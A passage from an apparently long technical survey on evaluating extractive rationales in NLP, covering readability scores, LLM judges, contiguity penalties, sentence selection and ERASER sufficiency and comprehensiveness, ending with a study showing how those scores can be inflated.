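| LIAR-PLUS, 1 | 20 / 5 / 5 | 14 / 7 / 9 |
| LIAR-PLUS, 2 | 11 / 14 / 5 | 13 / 10 / 7 |
| PubHealth, 1 | 15 / 15 / 0 | 12 / 18 / 0 |
| PubHealth, 2 | 21 / 9 / 0 | 21 / 9 / 0 |

In total, annotators gave the right verdict for 67 of 120 extracts and 60 of 120 final versions. The difference could be due to chance, but the study offers no evidence that the more "readable" final versions were more useful. For LIAR-PLUS, the paper gives higher percentages, such as 80 per cent for the first annotator's extracts, because it leaves out the "insufficient" answers. Counting those as failures lowers that figure to 67 per cent. The study had no random baseline, so it's unclear how much of this accuracy came from the explanations.

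One published example shows how a text can score better after editing but become wrong. The claim is that Muslim men had shot at hikers in California. A sentence in the extract states that there was no evidence of a crime by any of the men the police had detained. The editing program replaced the words about their detention with a misplaced phrase about campers and hikers. The paraphraser then turned the result into a fluent, grammatical sentence about a lack of evidence against "any of the campers or hikers", which makes the supposed victims the suspects. The new sentence has a Flesch score of 70.1, slightly higher than the original's 69.5.

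Rewriting also raises the question of whether the new text still reflects what the model used, which none of these scores address.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model to rate the text. In a typical example, *TrustJudge* (2025) asks for a coherence score from 1 to 5 based on logical flow, structure, consistency of argument, organisation and "overall readability". The model can in principle detect an unexplained "It" or a missing "not", but a single score for all five qualities doesn't show which one is lacking.

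Published tests differ widely on how well such judges agree with people. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge's fluency scores for 100 answers correlated at 0.86 with people's scores, and the averages were nearly equal (4.34 and 4.39). Cachola and colleagues had five smaller models rate the 60 scientific summaries, and the models' ratings correlated with readers' ratings at 0.45 to 0.56. These correlations are higher than those of any of the eight formulas, but they come from the best of three prompts.

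In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied how quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, affects the explanations that models write of their own answers. Forty-eight people and several judge models rated the coherence and trustworthiness of these explanations. The judge models mostly agreed with each other, especially about coherence, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, and never statistically significant.

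Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain this, since the raters agreed fairly well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for one kind of explanation and 0.64 for the other). A more likely reason is that the explanations differed very little in quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that when differences are this small, judges may rely on surface features like fluency and length. A judge that can distinguish broken text from good text may therefore be unable to rank two reasonable explanations. Agreement between several judges is also weak evidence that they are right, because they may all rely on the same surface features.

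Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. In their eye-tracking study, Gruteke Klein and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 which school grade each text would suit. The models' answers were also poor predictors of how much simplification helped readers, and three other versions of the prompt gave similar results. This doesn't show how well a current model would detect missing context in a snippet, because the three models judged the reading ease of complete news texts and have since been superseded.

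Of these tests, only the legal study by Namazov and colleagues used extractive rationales. Its best model judge agreed only moderately with an expert about whether extracts were sufficient. When the judges were shown examples of the expert's comments, nearly all of them reached fair agreement with the expert on sufficiency. The expert's verdicts on a case tended to stay the same across different sets of extracts, but Namazov and colleagues report that the models were inconsistent and often disagreed about the same document.

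Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, evaluated explanations of stock-market forecasts with four measures. They used Gunning Fog as a rough guide to style. They also removed key terms from each explanation and had a language model choose the missing words from a list, reasoning that clear writing should make them easier to guess. Third, they checked for statements that conflicted with basic economic principles. Finally, they had a model judge which of two explanations was more persuasive.

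When the researchers gave the system summaries of trends in the data, the contradiction rate fell from 0.087 to 0.065, but the Gunning Fog score stayed at 17.5 and the missing-word score barely changed (45.2 to 45.3 per cent). An evaluation based on readability alone would have missed the improvement.

Mundhra and colleagues also describe a way to check the judge. Another model paraphrases an explanation without changing its content, and the judge should then rate the two versions equally persuasive. A test for snippets would also need small changes that do alter the meaning. A judge that sees only the snippet may be correct to give "film good" and "not good" the same clarity score, because both are easy to read, but it must also infer opposite labels from them.

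## Training extractors to choose readable passages

Training can also include a score for readable wording, so that the extractor learns to avoid passages that score badly. Most select-then-predict models use a very simple one, which measures only whether the selected words are adjacent.

### The penalty on gaps

In full, the penalty in the training objective of Lei and colleagues is

Ω(z) = λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

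where zₜ is 1 if the extractor selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum counts the selected words. The second is the contiguity penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring marks and so counts how often the marks switch between 0 and 1. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues made λ₂ twice as large as λ₁. The table applies the penalty to "The film is not good", with the total in units of λ₁.

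| Snippet | Marks | Switches | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| film good | 0 1 0 0 1 | 3 | 8 |
| film is not good | 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 6 |
| not good | 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The film | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 4 |
| good | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The film is not good | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (nothing) | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Film good" has three switches and "not good" has only one, so the penalty favours the snippet that conveys the right label. But the penalty depends only on the positions of the selected words, so it is the same for "The film" as for "not good", even though "The film" gives no information about the reviewer's opinion.

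The penalty can still favor restoring missing words. Adding the two missing words to "film good" lowers the total from 8 to 6 and restores the "not". With these weights, closing a gap subtracts 4 from the total and each added word adds 1, so filling a gap of up to three words lowers the total. However, cutting "not good" down to "good" also lowers the total, from 4 to 3. Training favors keeping the "not" only if dropping it increases the error in the predicted label, which is the other part of the training objective.

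Closing gaps can also add unnecessary words. Sha and colleagues show a beer review in which one extractor selected "with" after "mouthfilling", apparently just because the words were adjacent.

Selecting every word and selecting none also produce zero switches, so both minimize the contiguity penalty. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, report that strengthening the penalty quickly led to one of these outcomes. They attribute this to the weak training signal in Lei and colleagues' design, which uses random samples of rationales to estimate how the extractor should change. A beer review of average length, 145 words, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible rationales. A strong penalty easily overwhelms these estimates, which Jain and colleagues note can also vary a lot from sample to sample.

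Later extractors have mostly kept the penalty but changed the terms used with it. *FR* (2022) also penalises selecting a share of words far from a preset target, which discourages the extractor from selecting everything or nothing. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes penalties on length and gaps as standard in this kind of model. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects appeals to moral values, squares the differences between neighbouring words and uses probabilities instead of 0s and 1s. This favours gradual edges, because a jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while going from 0 to 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

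### A penalty based on a language model

Sha and colleagues, who first published their method in 2021, object that the contiguity penalty treats all neighbouring pairs alike. In a criminal case, "He" and "stole" belong together much more than a full stop and the "He" after it. Their alternative uses a language model to distinguish such pairs:

L = −Σ mᵢ₋₁ log p(mᵢxᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here xᵢ is a word and mᵢ is its mark, which is close to 1 if the extractor selects the word and close to 0 if it doesn't. Because of the factor mᵢ₋₁, a position counts only if the extractor selected the word before it. If the extractor also selects the word at that position, the penalty depends on how well the language model predicted that word. If it doesn't, the language model scores a blank instead.

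Ordinary language models can't score a half-erased word, so Sha and colleagues trained one that gives each word a separate score between 0 and 1. A fully erased word always scores 0.5. Ending a passage before the end of the text therefore adds −ln 0.5, or 0.69, to the training penalty, and every word after the first in a passage adds −ln p, where p is its score. If "stole" scores 0.9 after "He", including it adds 0.11, while a word that scores 0.3 adds 1.20. The penalty therefore favors passages that continue through predictable words and stop before unpredictable ones.

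The paper's theorem states that, for the same number of selected words, consecutive words receive a lower penalty than scattered ones if all marks are close to 0 or 1 and blanks score about the same everywhere. These conditions aren't enough to guarantee that result. Two separate words in the middle of a text receive a penalty of 0.69 each, or 1.39 together. As a pair, they receive 0.69 plus −ln p, where p is the second word's score, so the penalty is lower only if p is above 0.5. If p is 0.3, the pair's penalty is 1.90.

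The proof avoids this problem by also assuming that the language model gives high scores to the words actually in the text. The guarantee therefore holds for predictable wording but may fail for a rare name such as "VIVO" in "he stole a VIVO X9".

Two other features of the formula limit how much it helps someone who reads the passage alone. The formula assigns no penalty to the first word of a passage, so "good" has a lower penalty than "not good", and the formula does nothing to stop the extractor from dropping the "not". The language model also predicts each word from all the preceding text, including words the extractor left out, so a passage can score well because it follows naturally from a sentence the reader never sees.

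### What the language-model penalty adds

Sha and colleagues tested the penalty on beer reviews by removing it from their system, and by replacing it with the contiguity penalty from HardKuma, a 2019 extractor. HardKuma's penalty also discourages gaps, but is easier to train with. Every version was adjusted to select the same share of words for a given aspect, 13 per cent for appearance and 7 per cent each for smell and palate. The table shows F1 scores for overlap with the passages annotators marked.

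| Aspect of the beer | Language-model penalty | Contiguity penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 84.0 | 82.8 | 65.0 |
| Smell | 61.7 | 58.5 | 47.1 |
| Palate | 71.7 | 69.5 | 60.4 |

Removing the penalty lowered the scores by 11 to 19 points, but replacing it lowered them by only 1 to 3. Most of the benefit therefore came from favouring adjacent words, and little from using a language model to decide which words belong together. Some gain was also likely regardless of readability, because the annotations of these reviews consist of whole sentences, so an extractor that finds the right sentence and stays inside it will overlap with them more.

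Sha and colleagues collected human ratings of rationales for legal judgments. The three tasks were to predict the relevant law, the charge and the length of the sentence in Chinese criminal cases. Six undergraduates at Peking University rated rationales for 300 examples per task, in shuffled order, for fluency, completeness and usefulness. They used a scale from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed. Each cell below gives the average ratings for the design of Lei and colleagues, HardKuma and the new system, in that order.

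| Task | Fluency | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3.45 / 3.78 / 4.02 | 2.46 / 3.21 / 3.78 | 4.71 / 4.65 / 4.72 |
| Charge | 3.45 / 3.44 / 4.23 | 2.35 / 3.26 / 3.89 | 3.67 / 4.01 / 4.65 |
| Length of sentence | 3.55 / 3.76 / 3.97 | 2.76 / 2.97 / 3.43 | 3.35 / 3.84 / 4.21 |

The new system had the highest average rating in every comparison, and the students agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.79 and 0.94). But it differs from the other two systems both in its language-model penalty and in training alongside a second model, which takes the full text as input and guides the selection. The students didn't rate a version without the language-model penalty or one with a contiguity penalty in its place, so the ratings can't show how much of the gain in fluency came from the language-model penalty.

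The length of the selected passages may have contributed too. On the smaller version of the dataset, all three systems selected equal shares of the text. On the larger version, the new system selected 20 per cent for laws and charges, while the others selected 14 per cent. The paper doesn't specify which version the 300 examples came from.

The ratings also don't measure what the students understood. The fluency question was about wording, and contrasted "He stole an iPhone in the room" with "stole iPhone room". The usefulness question was whether the words helped to explain the correct label. The top rating was for snippets from which a student could give that label, but students didn't have to guess a label before choosing that rating.

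Fluency and usefulness didn't always rise together either. For laws, the new system scored 0.57 higher on fluency than Lei and colleagues' design but only 0.01 higher on usefulness. For charges, HardKuma was no more fluent than that design but scored 0.34 higher on usefulness.

### Selecting whole sentences

An extractor that chooses only whole sentences needs no penalty to keep "not" and "good" together. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) split each document into sentences and had BERT, a small language model from 2018, attempt the task from each sentence separately. The model's most confident answer becomes the prediction, and the sentence that produced it becomes the rationale. During training, errors on a sentence count for more when the model's confidence in that sentence is high, so the model learns to be confident about sentences that lead to the right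 answer, without anyone marking which sentences those are.

The researchers used three datasets: FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), MultiRC (reading comprehension questions) and film reviews. They also trained a version on human rationales. In the table, precision is the share of selected sentences that belong to a human rationale.

| Dataset | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one sentence | Precision, one sentence | Accuracy, trained on human rationales | Precision, trained on human rationales |
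|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 34.6 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 | 50.1 | 85.8 | 86.9 |

On FEVER, using a single sentence barely reduced accuracy. For example, the article sentence "Crawford married four times" is enough to verify the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. On film reviews, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Glockner and colleagues explain that a review often contains evidence for both labels, so the model gives the wrong answer if its most confident prediction comes from a sentence of strong praise in a negative review. The small number of training reviews and their length probably made the problem worse.

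One sentence may be too little for a reader as well, as an example from MultiRC shows. Every human rationale in this dataset has at least two sentences. For a question about what we see when we see lightning, the rationale is "Eventually the electrons are discharged. This is what we see as lightning." A reader given only the second sentence couldn't tell what "this" is, and lightning isn't mentioned in the first.

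Letting the model select two sentences raised its precision on MultiRC from 34.6 to 44.4 when it was trained without human rationales, although results varied a lot between training runs. Even after training on human rationales, the two-sentence model both found a complete rationale and gave the right answer for only 7.1 per cent of the questions.

Selecting whole sentences also makes the explanation less exact. Glockner and colleagues point out that the model may have used only part of a selected sentence. Someone who reads "Crawford married four times" can't tell whether the model relied on the number, the verb or the name.

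### Connected passages in recent extractors

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the contiguity penalty by building the connection between neighbours into the marks themselves. Their method MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß first published in 2023, explains a finished classifier by searching for the parts of a text that support its label. It gives each word i a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the weight spreads to the words around it:

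influence of word i on word j = wᵢ × exp(−d² ÷ σᵢ),

where d is the distance between the words. The mark of a word is the sum of all the influences on it, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by a sigmoid function. Suppose that "good" has a weight of 4 and "not" has a weight of −1, and ignore the other words. If the width of "good" is 0.2, its influence barely reaches "not", whose mark is 0.27. With a width of 10, the mark of "not" rises to 0.93. The method rewards large widths but allows small ones, so a passage can still end abruptly where the classifier's behaviour calls for it.

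Without the reward for width, MaRC's word-by-word overlap with human rationales for film reviews fell only from 0.473 to 0.447. Its score for matching whole passages fell much further, from 0.163 to 0.091. The passage score counts a passage as found if the words it shares with a selected passage make up more than half of all the words in either.

The 2025 system by Brinner and Zarrieß trains a classifier to produce such marks itself. MaRC can take two or three minutes per text, whereas this system produces the label and the rationale in one step. Its classifier trains on the full text, so it doesn't lose accuracy the way select-then-predict models usually do. But because the classifier sees more than the rationale, the system can't guarantee, as those models do, that the prediction depends only on the rationale.

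Extractors can also learn from human annotators to select connected passages. *Less Is Moral* trains its selector on human rationales as well as with the squared penalty, then uses the selection to direct the model's attention within the full text. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) trains an extractor for tweets in a similar way, with a layer that considers neighbouring words. Since people tend to mark phrases or sentences, an extractor that imitates them should select fewer isolated words. But it may also learn to leave out context that the annotators could see and people reading only the rationale cannot.

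### Overlap with human rationales as a stand-in for readers

Researchers usually judge whether an extractor's selections make sense to people by measuring their overlap with human rationales. The evaluations of MaRC and its 2025 successor both use this overlap and scores computed from the model. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that strong overlap indicates a sensible rationale.

The running example shows how weak this evidence can be. If a person marks "not good", the snippets "good" and "not" each contain one of the two marked words and no others, so each gets an F1 score of 0.67. "Film good" scores 0.50 even though it reverses the meaning. "Is not good", which any reader would understand, scores 0.80 instead of 1 because of the extra "is".

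Scores for individual words also do not show how scattered a selection is. The next table, from the 2025 paper, covers film reviews. Each method selected as many words as the annotators had marked, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Overlap in words | Overlap in passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.312 | 0.002 |
| Design of Lei and colleagues | 0.508 | 0.066 |
| 2025 system of Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.544 | 0.195 |
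| Model trained on human rationales | 0.626 | 0.169 |

The first two extractors have similar word overlap with people's selections, but the newer one's passage overlap is three times as high, though still low at 0.195. Passage overlap is therefore the better clue to readability.

The result also depends on who marked the text. The original annotators marked about 7 per cent of the words in these film reviews, while those who later re-marked the test reviews chose about 31 per cent. Brinner and Zarrieß say this mismatch is why their system beat the model trained on human rationales at matching passages. An extractor's score on this measure could therefore rise or fall without any change in how readable its selections are.

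Annotators also disagree with each other. *Learning to Explain*, a 2026 paper with the same title as the earlier work on ten-word explanations, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for sentences from film reviews, 0.64 for judgements of grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. The first two figures may be too high, because the annotators checked rationales that a language model had proposed.

In some datasets, the human rationale is a free-text explanation rather than a passage from the input. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) turns these explanations into reference rationales by finding every stretch that also occurs word for word in the input, then combining their positions. The reference can therefore include words from separate parts of the input, even if nobody would choose to read them together.

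### Whether any of these methods helps readers understand

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these training objectives improves understanding. A direct test would train the same extractor with and without a penalty, keep the rationales the same length, and ask people to choose the label and say what the text means. The closest evidence is from Jain and colleagues, whose readers found consecutive snippets much easier to read than scattered ones but weren't consistently better at choosing the label from them. That study didn't isolate the effect of a training penalty, and the fluency ratings from Sha and colleagues don't either, because they compare whole systems.

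In the legal study by Namazov and colleagues, an expert read the connected passages that MaRC extracted and found them inadequate in most cases. The other method did slightly worse, but ten cases are too few to show that connected passages helped.

The expert also noticed that extracts sometimes left out crucial terms just before or after the selected passage, cutting off a key fact mid-sentence. Spreading a word's influence to its neighbours makes passages longer, but the formula uses only distance and does not account for where clauses begin or end. Selecting whole sentences would prevent these cuts, but Glockner and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on film reviews.

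## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: scores computed from the model

Researchers can also test a rationale on the model whose output it is meant to explain. They delete part of the text, run the model again and record how much its confidence in the original prediction changes. If the rationale accounts for the prediction, that confidence should stay high when the model receives only the rationale and fall when it receives only the rest of the text.

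### From conditions to scores

The demand that a rationale be sufficient goes back to Lei and colleagues. Yu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added comprehensiveness to catch selectors that pass on the label in code. A coded rationale can be sufficient, but it leaves the words that express the reviewer's opinion in the rest of the text, where another program could use them to predict the label. The two conditions are

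sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h,

where X is the text, R the rationale, Rᶜ the unselected words and Y the correct label. H is entropy, here the uncertainty that remains about the label, and h is a fixed margin. The unselected words must therefore leave the label considerably less certain than the rationale does.

To enforce the second condition, Yu and colleagues trained an extra network to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the selector to make that network fail. They tried this with a selector that first guesses the label from the full text. Without the extra network, one predictor labelled 87.0 per cent of beer reviews correctly from the rationales, and another labelled 85.8 per cent correctly from the unselected words. With the extra network, these figures fell to 85.3 and 73.6 per cent. For one negative review, the selection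 changed from ". looks", "no" and "no" to "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which is much clearer. A condition on the unselected words can therefore help readers, although it does not require the rationale to be readable.

DeYoung and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores for the ERASER benchmark:

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ.

Here m(x)ⱼ is the model's confidence in its predicted label j given the full text x. The other two terms are its confidence in the same label given only the rationale r, and given the text without the rationale. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Either score can be negative, because a model sometimes becomes more confident after a deletion.

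The ERASER scores are narrower than the original conditions, which concerned how well a predictor trained for the purpose could recover the correct label. The scores measure only how one already trained model responds when parts of the text are removed.

The table shows the scores for two invented classifiers that both classify "The film is not good" as negative with 95 per cent confidence. One responds to the words "not good", and the other labels any review containing the word "film" as negative.

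| Classifier | Rationale | Confidence from rationale | Confidence from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to "not good" | not good | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Responds to "not good" | film good | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Responds to "film" | not good | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Responds to "film" | film good | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

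For the second classifier, "film good" correctly gets the better scores because it contains the word that decided the label, but it would still mislead a reader.

### A better score than no loss at all

The examples from Feng and colleagues show the same problem in real models. Reducing one question to "did" raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. This gives a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the zero a rationale gets when it leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

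| Original | What remained | Model's answer | Confidence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | Colorado Springs experiments | 0.78 → 0.91 | −0.13 |
| What color is the flower? | flower? | yellow | 0.827 → 0.819 | 0.008 |
| Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | contradiction | 0.977 → 0.706 | 0.271 |

A person looking at the picture might guess that "flower?" asks about colour. The third example is more misleading. The model compared the sentence with another about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. A person shown that second sentence with only the word "dancing" would probably say that the two agree, but the model still assigned a 71 per cent probability to a contradiction.

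Some of the model's confidence may have come from the accompanying paragraph, picture or sentence. Comprehensiveness might also have indicated a problem. The question is still easy to follow without "did", so the model would probably have kept its answer when the word was deleted, giving a score near zero. But that would show only that the model didn't need "did", and a clear, relevant word that it didn't need would score just as badly.

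### Averaging over several lengths

When a rationale consists of the highest-scoring words, someone has to set its length, and DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. As *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out, this makes scores from different datasets incomparable. The benchmark therefore also has an averaged version:

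average comprehensiveness = (1 ÷ (|B| + 1)) × Σₖ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ].

B is a set of five cut-offs, at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and rₖ contains all the words up to cut-off k. The sum starts at k = 0, before any deletion. If a model's confidence is 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.68 below its original level at the six steps, the average is 1.50 ÷ 6 = 0.25. Average sufficiency is calculated the same way, with m(rₖ)ⱼ as the second term.

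The average score evaluates an ordering of the words, not a snippet that anyone would read. Film reviews in the benchmark average 774 tokens, so the cut-offs range from about 8 to 387 tokens. A method could do well at one end of that range and badly at the other.

The table shows results for film reviews. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the method gives high ranks to the words people marked.

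| Method | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME had the best scores computed from the model, but its agreement with people was barely above random. On SNLI, LIME did best on all three measures, so the two kinds of evaluation don't always conflict, but a method's scores on one poorly predict its scores on the other.

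Comparing rationales with random words matters as much here as in experiments with readers. On FEVER, the words with the highest attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random words. On SNLI, they did worse than random words, scoring 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better).

### How rationales marked by people score

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) computed these scores for the human rationales in six datasets. The datasets were long film reviews, short extracts from film reviews (SST), Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks (WikiAttack), MultiRC, FEVER and SNLI. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model.

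They reversed sufficiency so that a higher score is better, defining it as 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ). A gain in confidence scores the same as no change. Under this definition, "did" gets 1, the highest possible score.

Human rationales often scored poorly. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on most of the six datasets, but on five of them the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models. Removing the rationales lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, so it could often still predict the label without the passages that people considered important.

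A low score can have very different causes. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the human rationale is the sentence "It was released on July 1, 1997, by his Bad Boy record label". Its sufficiency was 0.005, because the model lost nearly all its confidence. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the annotator leaving out the album's title, which is in the previous sentence. Someone who read the snippet next to the claim would probably assume that "It" meant the album, but couldn't be certain.

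In one SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. The human rationale, "sits" and "laying", had a sufficiency of only 0.002. Most people could tell from these two words that the sentences conflict, so this low score comes from a flaw in the model.

High scores can be just as misleading. Annotators marked nothing in the friendly comment "makes sense . have a good one .", since it contains no attack. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model answers "no attack" even when it receives no text. To correct for such habits, Carton and colleagues also measure how far confidence falls when the model receives nothing. If D is the fall in confidence, with any rise counted as zero, their normalised scores come to

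normalised sufficiency = 1 − D(rationale only) ÷ D(nothing)

normalised comprehensiveness = D(text without rationale) ÷ D(nothing),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model is 0.95 confident with the full text, 0.92 with the rationale and 0.90 with no text at all. The original sufficiency is 0.97, but the normalised score is 1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40, because the model had little confidence to lose. If the model is equally confident with no text, the normalised scores are undefined.

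Normalising sharply lowered the sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments in WikiAttack. It also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between true and false claims in FEVER. But it can't make the scores stable. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, while both normalised scores kept changing as training continued.

A model can also become less confident without becoming less accurate. Human rationales for MultiRC and SST had nearly identical sufficiency, about 0.85, but when RoBERTa received only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

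Carton and colleagues also deleted random words from the human rationales in steps and recomputed the scores each time. If a rationale is redundant, sufficiency should fall slowly, because any few of its words are enough, and comprehensiveness should fall quickly, because each deleted word returns useful evidence to the rest of the text. If the words are useful only in combination, the pattern should reverse. Film reviews showed the first pattern and MultiRC showed the second, which makes sense because MultiRC rationales contain several interdependent sentences. A reader needs both sentences about lightning for the same reason, so these curves are closer than the basic scores to something readers would notice.

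Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. If an extractor imitated people perfectly, its rationales would score as poorly on sufficiency as human ones do, and an extractor with perfect sufficiency might select text that no person would mark. People may still be able to use a rationale that scores low, since readers in Jain and colleagues' study did very well with human rationales for film reviews.

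### When the two scores disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses an invented model with four input features, which could be four words, and the model's confidence is 1 when it has all four.

| Rationale | Confidence from rationale | Confidence from the rest | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
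|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Words 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency, while words 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness. The model and the prediction are the same in both rows, and both scores are calculated correctly.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree much more in some real data. The rationale "sits" and "laying" scored very poorly on sufficiency but had a comprehensiveness of 0.999. The opposite happened with an abusive Wikipedia comment in which the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The marked insult had a perfect sufficiency of 1.0 in the version used by Carton and colleagues, but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other insult was enough for the model to keep its answer.

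Shanklin and colleagues argue that a rationale is ambiguous, because it could mean either that its words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second. In their view, better measurement won't settle which meaning is correct, because that depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who reads a snippet instead of a long document needs the first claim to be true, while someone checking whether a model also relied on an applicant's age needs the second.

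They illustrate this with the notices in which US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. In one invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Correcting either factor in the combination would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason would. The notice is easy to read and divides the points consistently, but it omits the changes that would help the applicant most.

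### Text unlike anything in training

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how a model responds to text with pieces missing, but most models train only on complete texts. A model's confidence may fall because the wording is broken rather than because important information is gone. It may also stay high when the remaining text doesn't justify it, which is how Feng and colleagues explain the result for "did".

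A related problem affects rationales built from word scores. Leaving out one word at a time measures each word's importance while all the others are present, but sufficiency tests the top-scoring words alone. When Feng and colleagues shortened a question about which company won free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. Words that each score well in the full text may therefore have low sufficiency as a group.

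One repair is to delete the supposedly important words from the training data, train a new model on what remains and measure how much worse it does. The new model has been trained on incomplete text, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that it is no longer the model the rationale was meant to explain. Another repair is to add randomly masked texts to the original model's training. This keeps a single model, but only people who can train the model themselves can use this method.

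Training on masked texts teaches a model to answer from fragments, whereas the extra training that Feng and colleagues gave their models teaches them to be unsure about fragments. A fragment like "spend Astor money on ?" might have excellent sufficiency after masked training and very poor sufficiency after theirs. The researcher has to decide which response to a fragment is right, because neither version of the score can be used to settle that.

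The method of deletion may matter less. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) either removed the words outside the rationale or replaced them with a mask, and the two methods gave similar sufficiency scores for four models. But both methods produce incomplete sentences, so the similar scores don't show that the models respond sensibly to such text.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

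Hsia and colleagues inflated both scores by exploiting the difference between complete and incomplete texts. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, a rationale or a text with its rationale removed. For full texts, their program returned the original model's prediction. It reported complete confidence in the predicted label for rationales and zero confidence in that label for texts with the rationale removed.

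If a model is 70 per cent confident in its prediction for a review, and 40 per cent confident once the rationale is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If the model instead detects that text has been removed and outputs zero confidence, comprehensiveness rises to 0.70, even though the prediction and rationale for the full review are unchanged.

On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of rationales chosen by attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1 score for predicting labels stayed at 92.4. On FEVER, it raised the comprehensiveness of even random words from 0.04 to 0.91, whereas LIME scored 0.09 without it. The F1 score on FEVER fell slightly, from 90.7 to 90.0, because the detector sometimes misclassified a full text as a cut one.

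Sufficiency rose much less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews, because there was less room to improve. The original model was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when given only the rationale, a tenth of the words. But it was also 77.7 per cent confident when given only the other nine tenths, evidently because reviews repeat themselves, which helps models as well as readers.

The two scores have a simple relationship. In the ERASER versions, subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels out the confidence on the full text:

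comprehensiveness − sufficiency = m(r)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ.

This combined score depends only on two incomplete texts and can't be more than 1. With the trick, the score for rationales that LIME chose for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, rose from 0.16 to 1.

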